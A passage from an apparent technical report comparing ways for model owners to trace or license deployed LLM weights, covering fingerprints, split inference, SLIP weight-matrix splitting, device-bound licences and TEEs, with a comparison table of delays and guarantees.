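Fingerprints can help when a model turns up in public. Nasery and colleagues describe Llama3-V, a 2024 model built on another group's work without credit. Its makers withdrew it after outsiders probed its answers and recognised the original. That year, an anonymous user also posted miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately with early customers.

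Outsiders cannot send test questions to a model that runs on someone's laptop or inside a hospital's network, so for these users n is zero and P is also zero, whatever share of their calls they hide. A user who signs the licence and reports nothing runs no risk of being caught as long as he keeps the model to himself. The deposit doesn't change this, because the owner never gets the evidence needed to keep the money.

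### Keeping part of the model on the server

An owner can log private users' calls by keeping a small but necessary part of the model on his server, so that the device has to contact the server during every call. This needs no special hardware or permission from the phone maker. The log is also kept on the server. As with a shielded partition, the log stays complete only while the user can't rebuild the missing part.

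The simplest way is to divide the model by layers. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines an arrangement in which the device runs the first layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and computes the scores for the next token, but never receives the text itself.

The device has to contact the server for every token. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) puts a round trip over the internet at about 100 milliseconds, which adds 50 seconds to a 500-token answer. The paper describes its design as three to five times slower. To save time, it uses speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, so one exchange can cover more than one token. If each exchange produced three tokens, the added wait would fall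 to about 17 seconds.

Activations can reveal much of a user's text. In the same study, an attacker at the server recovered about 59 per cent of the user's tokens when the device ran two layers, and 35 per cent when it ran eight. Each extra layer on the device took about 3 milliseconds per token on a home graphics card, so better privacy adds little delay. But a model's owner is well placed to carry out this attack, because the owner made the layers on the device and knows their weights.

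Both designs aim to protect the user from the server, so the server can hold most of the model. For tracing, the owner would rather run most of the model on the device, but the fewer layers stay on the server, the easier they are to replace with retrained layers from a public model. If the server returns activations instead of finished tokens, each exchange gives the user thousands of numbers to train on.

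### Splitting every weight matrix

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a design developed mainly at Microsoft, divides individual weight matrices instead of whole layers. A standard method called singular value decomposition breaks each matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, or components, ranked by size. The server keeps the few largest and the device gets the rest. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten of these components from one layer could ruin the model, raising its perplexity from around 10 to thousands.

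The server also has to hide its part while the two sides compute together. If the weights are (3, 2) and the input is (2, 1), the result should be 8. The server holds (2, 1) of the weights and the device holds the remaining (1, 1). The server adds random numbers, say (4, 3), to the input and sends the device (6, 4). The device multiplies these by its own weights and returns 6 + 4 = 10. The server has already worked out that the random numbers contribute 4 + 3 = 7, so it subtracts 7 to get 3. It then adds the result from its own share, 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and gets 8.

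In the real protocol, all sums wrap around at a large prime, so the masked inputs look completely random to the device. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that these messages reveal nothing about the server's weights beyond what the model's answers reveal. The server also checks the device's results with Freivalds' algorithm, as Slalom does, and stops if they are wrong.

The proof covers the messages but assumes that the weights already on the device do not help a thief who can also query the model. Refael and colleagues call this assumption a hypothesis and support it with experiments. When they fine-tuned the exposed part of a small model on public data, it recovered some of the model's ability, but keeping more of the model on the server limited the recovery.

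The hypothesis is doubtful for fine-tuned versions of public models. The exposed matrix is the original minus a low-rank matrix, and Zhou and colleagues overcame similar low-rank masks when they had the public model for comparison. A user might be able to get a good approximation of the missing components directly from the public model.

*SLIP* also requires a lot of computing and network time. Each pass through the model needs fresh random numbers, which the server has to multiply by the device's weights in advance. This takes as much arithmetic as the device's share of the work, so doing it in advance shortens the user's wait but saves the owner little computing. If a model has 32 layers and each needs one exchange of 100 milliseconds, a 500-token answer requires almost 27 minutes of network time.

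Splitting fewer layers would reduce the delay. But if a split layer has unsplit layers on both sides, the device's user can read that layer's input and output and solve for the missing weights, as they could with a single encrypted layer.

The user gains no privacy in return, because both sides can read the full input and output. The owner can log everything, as with an API.

### Binding the weights to one machine

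Tying a licence to one device takes less effort, but it doesn't record calls. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, the model vendor's licensing server checks an attestation report from the device, then encrypts the key to the weights so that only that device can decrypt it. Someone who copies the encrypted weights and the licence to a second machine can't decrypt the weights there.

The proposal allows a TPM, TrustZone, SGX or Apple's Secure Enclave to do this job, but they don't give the same protection. A TPM or Secure Enclave can guard a key but can't run the model. With either one, the licence stops casual copying, but a skilled user can still copy the decrypted weights from ordinary memory. Only a TEE that also runs the model would prevent both kinds of copying.

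The proposal's chained record of inferences doesn't supply the missing log. The TPM signs whatever record the inference program submits, without checking that the model produced the answer, and a call that the program doesn't submit leaves no trace. The TPM can also show which system software the machine started, but that would help only if the approved software stopped the user from running the weights in any other program.

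Hardware-bound licensing of model weights is not new, although the proposal claims it is. *MLCapsule* sealed weights to one device in 2018, and Offline Model Guard gave each enclave its own key in 2020. The proposal does add a plan for distributing updates, in which a device downloads only the weights that changed. It estimates that this makes minor updates 95 to 98 per cent smaller.

Small updates could make a licence slightly more informative. If the owner issued a new key with each monthly update, he would learn how many machines still used the model, but not how many calls each machine made that month.

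### The options compared

The last two rows of the table show full tracing in a TEE on a device whose maker allows it. The delays are for a 500-token answer and a 100-millisecond round trip.

| Measure | What it assumes | Delay per call | Offline use | What the owner can trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and deposit | The host serves the public and can't evade the tests | About 0.1 s to report a call | Only without reporting | Reported calls, and signs of cheating by public hosts |
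| Layers on the server | The user can't rebuild them | About 50 s, less with speculative decoding | No | Every call, until someone rebuilds the layers |
| Device-bound licence | The user can't copy the decrypted weights | None | Yes | Licensed machines, but no calls |
| TEE, owner approves each call | The TEE resists its holder | About 0.1 s | No | Every call |
| TEE, device counts calls | The TEE resists its holder and the counter can't go back | About 0.02 s | Until the lease runs out | Every call, if the log arrives |

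An owner whose customers are mostly public services can start with fingerprints, since they hardly affect the model and the deposit gives hosts a reason to be honest. A firm that sells a model for use on private laptops would learn nothing from fingerprints, but it can use a device-bound licence to charge per machine, which may be enough.

Keeping some of the model's layers on the server is the only one of the three weaker measures that can log a private user's calls, but it requires a good connection throughout each answer. An owner who can rely on that connection should consider running the whole model on his server and offering it through an API. Splitting the model saves him some computing and may keep part of the prompt from him, but an API would answer faster and wouldn't put any weights in the user's hands.
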